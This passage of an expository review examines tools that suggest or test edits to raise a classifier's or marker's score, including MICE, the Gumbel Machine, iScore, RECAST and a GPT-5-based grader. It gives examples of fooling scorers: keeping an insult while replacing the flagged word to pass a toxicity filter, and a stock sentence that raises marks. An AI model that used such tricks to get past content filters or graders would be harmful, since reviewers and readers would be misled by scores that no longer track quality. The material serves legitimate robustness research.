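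These gains were in human-judged quality, and Wang and colleagues did not find such gains with word-level explanations. This may be because advice such as "go into more detail" leaves people to decide what to write. They probably add something useful when they follow it, while swapping one word for another may change little except the score.

### Testing a whole rewrite

Software can rewrite the text and test the result as a whole, instead of suggesting separate edits. The test then covers every interaction among the changes. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) did this in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* to explain classifiers to their developers by showing what would have to be different for the classifier to choose another label.

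The method uses an editor, a language model called T5 that is first trained to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. To change a review's label from positive to negative, the software blanks out the words with the largest gradients, and the editor generates 15 versions that fit "negative". The software repeats this with four different amounts of blanking, runs the classifier on every version and keeps the best three for another round. It stops as soon as one version gets the new label. Each round after the first takes 180 runs of the classifier.

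The method changed the label every time when tested on a version of RoBERTa that classified film reviews, and its edits affected 17.3% of the words on average. A typical review took about 15 seconds to edit. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, which are harder, the method changed the answer 91.5% of the time and altered about a third of the words.

Attributions are useful here for choosing which words to blank out, both when training the editor and during the search. When Ross and colleagues trained the editor on randomly chosen blanks instead, the method still changed the label of every film review, but it altered 25.7% of the words. The method ran every edited version through the classifier, so it didn't have to rely on the gradients to predict what an edit would do.

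A writer who accepts only part of a rewrite loses this guarantee. In a 230-word review, 17.3% of the words is about 40, and a writer might like only half of those changes. The software has scored the full rewrite but not the half that the writer kept. Ross and colleagues also note that a smaller set of the same edits might have been enough, so some of the 40 changes may be unnecessary.

#### Rewriting towards a better mark

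Changing a label is a simpler goal than raising a mark. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, generate a version of a student's text that should get a particular mark on one criterion but otherwise stay close to the original. They argue that students learn more easily from an improved version of their own work than from a model answer in a different style.

The method uses the randomness in how a language model writes. At each step, the model gives every possible token a number. Adding a certain kind of random noise to these numbers and choosing the token with the highest total is equivalent to the usual random draw. The software finds noise that would have made the model write exactly the student's text. It then changes the prompt to ask for a higher mark and runs the model again with the same noise. Where the new prompt makes little difference, the model tends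 to choose the student's own words again. A setting called β controls how strongly the noise pulls the text towards the original.

McNichols and colleagues tested this on student summaries with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained on marked student work. To check the rewrites, they used a version of GPT-4.1-mini trained to mark summaries. Agreement between the intended marks and the marks it gave was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the Llama model for a minimal edit without this training gave 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.60 when its prompt included examples of each mark. On longer essays, Sonnet did better than the new method, with 0.48 against 0.40.

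The rewrites often don't get the intended mark, and the method doesn't check them before showing them. A tool could generate several and keep only those the scorer gives that mark. The rewrites are also less minimal than they sound. Their average similarity to the student's summary was 0.39, so turning one text into the other would take character edits equal to about 60% of the longer text's length.

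Four teachers compared these rewrites of 50 summaries with rewrites from the simple prompt. When they thought one version was closer to the original, they chose the new method's version 62% of the time. They saw no significant difference in how much the rewrites improved the summaries or how useful they were for teaching. No students took part, so we don't know whether students would learn from such a rewrite or just copy it.

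### Letting writers test their own edits

Live re-scoring works with any edit a writer can type, including words that no software would suggest. But a live score may not be enough by itself. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, people who had only the live score changed BERT's label on 15% of the training reviews.

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether experimenting helps people work with a model's predictions. In one task, people read a short biography and decided which of five professions the person had. Some could delete any word and see whether the model's prediction changed, while others saw only its prediction and ordinary highlights. In two other tasks, people judged whether a defendant would break the terms of release or commit another crime. Each task had 1,296 participants.

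People who could experiment were no more accurate than people with ordinary highlights, and they agreed with the model's wrong predictions just as often. They found the help more useful in the two tasks about defendants, but not in the task with biographies. In a pilot study, people either ignored the interactive features or played with them at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

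This result is weaker evidence against live testing than it may seem. Participants were judging whether a prediction was right, which they couldn't determine from the effect of deleting a word. The models were also linear, so each word had a fixed weight that the highlights already showed. A writer who wants a higher score can learn more from testing edits when the model is one where a word's effect depends on the other words in the text.

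*iScore* offers some evidence that experimenting reveals a model's faults. Coscia and colleagues gave the tool to three engineers for a month. It re-scored the engineers' own revisions, and it also automatically replaced words with synonyms, hid words or whole sentences, and scored each result. The engineers found that removing the first sentence of a summary could lower its score by almost 90%, and that removing punctuation also lowered scores sharply. However, they had helped to design the tool, and they were looking for faults in their own models rather than trying to improve a draft. One of them remarked that the automatic changes affected one word at a time and wondered about testing longer phrases.

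#### Saying what the software has not tested

A tool that shows an untested number can at least label it as untested, as the detector in *NotAI.AI* does with a note beside its adjusted probability. Word length shows why the note is necessary. An average word length between about 3.9 and 4.9 letters usually counts as evidence of a human writer, while shorter and longer averages both count towards a machine. If a text averages 5 letters, subtracting the contribution of word length only removes its push towards "machine". If the writer brings the average down to 4.5, the feature will probably push towards "human", so the probability may fall further than the display suggested. If the average drops to 3.8, the push towards "machine" may return. Shorter words also change the text's readability, which is a separate feature.

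Nobody has tested whether users understand this warning or act on it. For word suggestions, a more useful warning might be that the projected score applies only to that one replacement in the current draft.

### Better scores without better comments

All these tests measure how an edit changes the score, not whether it improves the text. RECAST's evaluation shows how much the two can differ.

Wright and colleagues asked 50 people to make toxic comments less toxic. Each person edited four comments in an ordinary text editor, watched a video about RECAST and then edited four more with it. The tool worked as designed, and the classifier labelled only 2.4% of the assisted edits as toxic, compared with 9.9% of the unassisted ones.

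Another 1,458 people then rated the comments, and on average they found the assisted edits more toxic than the unassisted ones. Both sets preserved the original meaning about 60% of the time, so closeness to the original meaning doesn't explain the difference. The tool seems to have made people more cautious. They were less likely to make a mild comment worse, but also less likely to greatly improve a very toxic one. Everyone used the tool second, so tiredness may have contributed.

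One participant worked out the classifier's flaw by experimenting. An affectionate sentence about a friend scored 100% when it contained a swear word, while "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" scored 2%. The classifier had learned mostly from explicit insults. Without the tool, a person might drop an insult altogether, but someone with a list of approved replacements can keep the insult and change the rude word.

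In an even simpler example, Ross and colleagues' method made the classifier label a glowing film review negative by changing the rating at the end from "7/10" to "4/10". The edit passed the test, and it is useful to a developer who wants to know what the classifier relies on. But it would be bad advice for a writer who wanted the review to sound more critical.

#### Why searching makes the gap wider

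A scorer can be fairly accurate on ordinary texts and still mislead a tool that searches for the highest score. Suppose an edit's effect on the score is its real effect on quality plus an error by the scorer, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. When a tool picks an edit because it raised the score, the expected share of the gain that is real is

real share = (spread of real effects)² / [(spread of real effects)² + (spread of errors)²]

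where the spread is the standard deviation. If both spreads are the same, half of the gain is real. If the errors have three times the spread, the real share is 1 / (1 + 9), so an edit that adds 10 points to the score improves the text by only 1 point on average.

Swapping a single word usually makes little difference to quality, so the scorer's errors could easily be larger than the real effect. Scoring the edit several times doesn't help, because this kind of error is the same every time. Checking the edit with a second scorer that makes different mistakes, or asking a person, would help.

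#### Are newer scorers harder to fool?

RECAST's classifier is old, and some newer systems respond much less to irrelevant changes. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* tests a scorer built on GPT-5 models that marks short answers about handling difficult situations on a scale from 1 to 5. Duplicating answers lowered the average mark only slightly, from 3.11 to 2.82. With an older kind of scorer, duplication had shifted marks by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. Adding a sentence that named the skill being assessed made practically no difference to the GPT-5 scorer's marks.

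Spelling hardly affected the marks either, as intended, since the test does not assess language. The average mark stayed nearly the same until random errors affected more than about 30% of the characters, at which point a human reader would struggle with the text. Adding a stock sentence promising to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" did help a little, raising the average mark to 3.28.

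These results are encouraging, although they come from the company that built the scorer. The researchers chose the changes in advance, and the results are mostly averages, whereas a suggestion tool tries many changes to one text and keeps whichever raise its score. When random errors affected 10% of the characters, the average mark was 3.21, slightly higher than with no errors. The difference may be due to chance, but some answers must have received a higher mark with the errors than without them, and a tool that kept every edit with a higher score would have recommended those misspellings.

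The gap between score and quality matters less when the score is wrong. If a filter flags a friendly comment for its slang, the writer only needs to get the comment past the filter, not improve it, and a tested replacement can do that. Wright and colleagues wanted RECAST to help such people and to give them evidence for a complaint about the filter.
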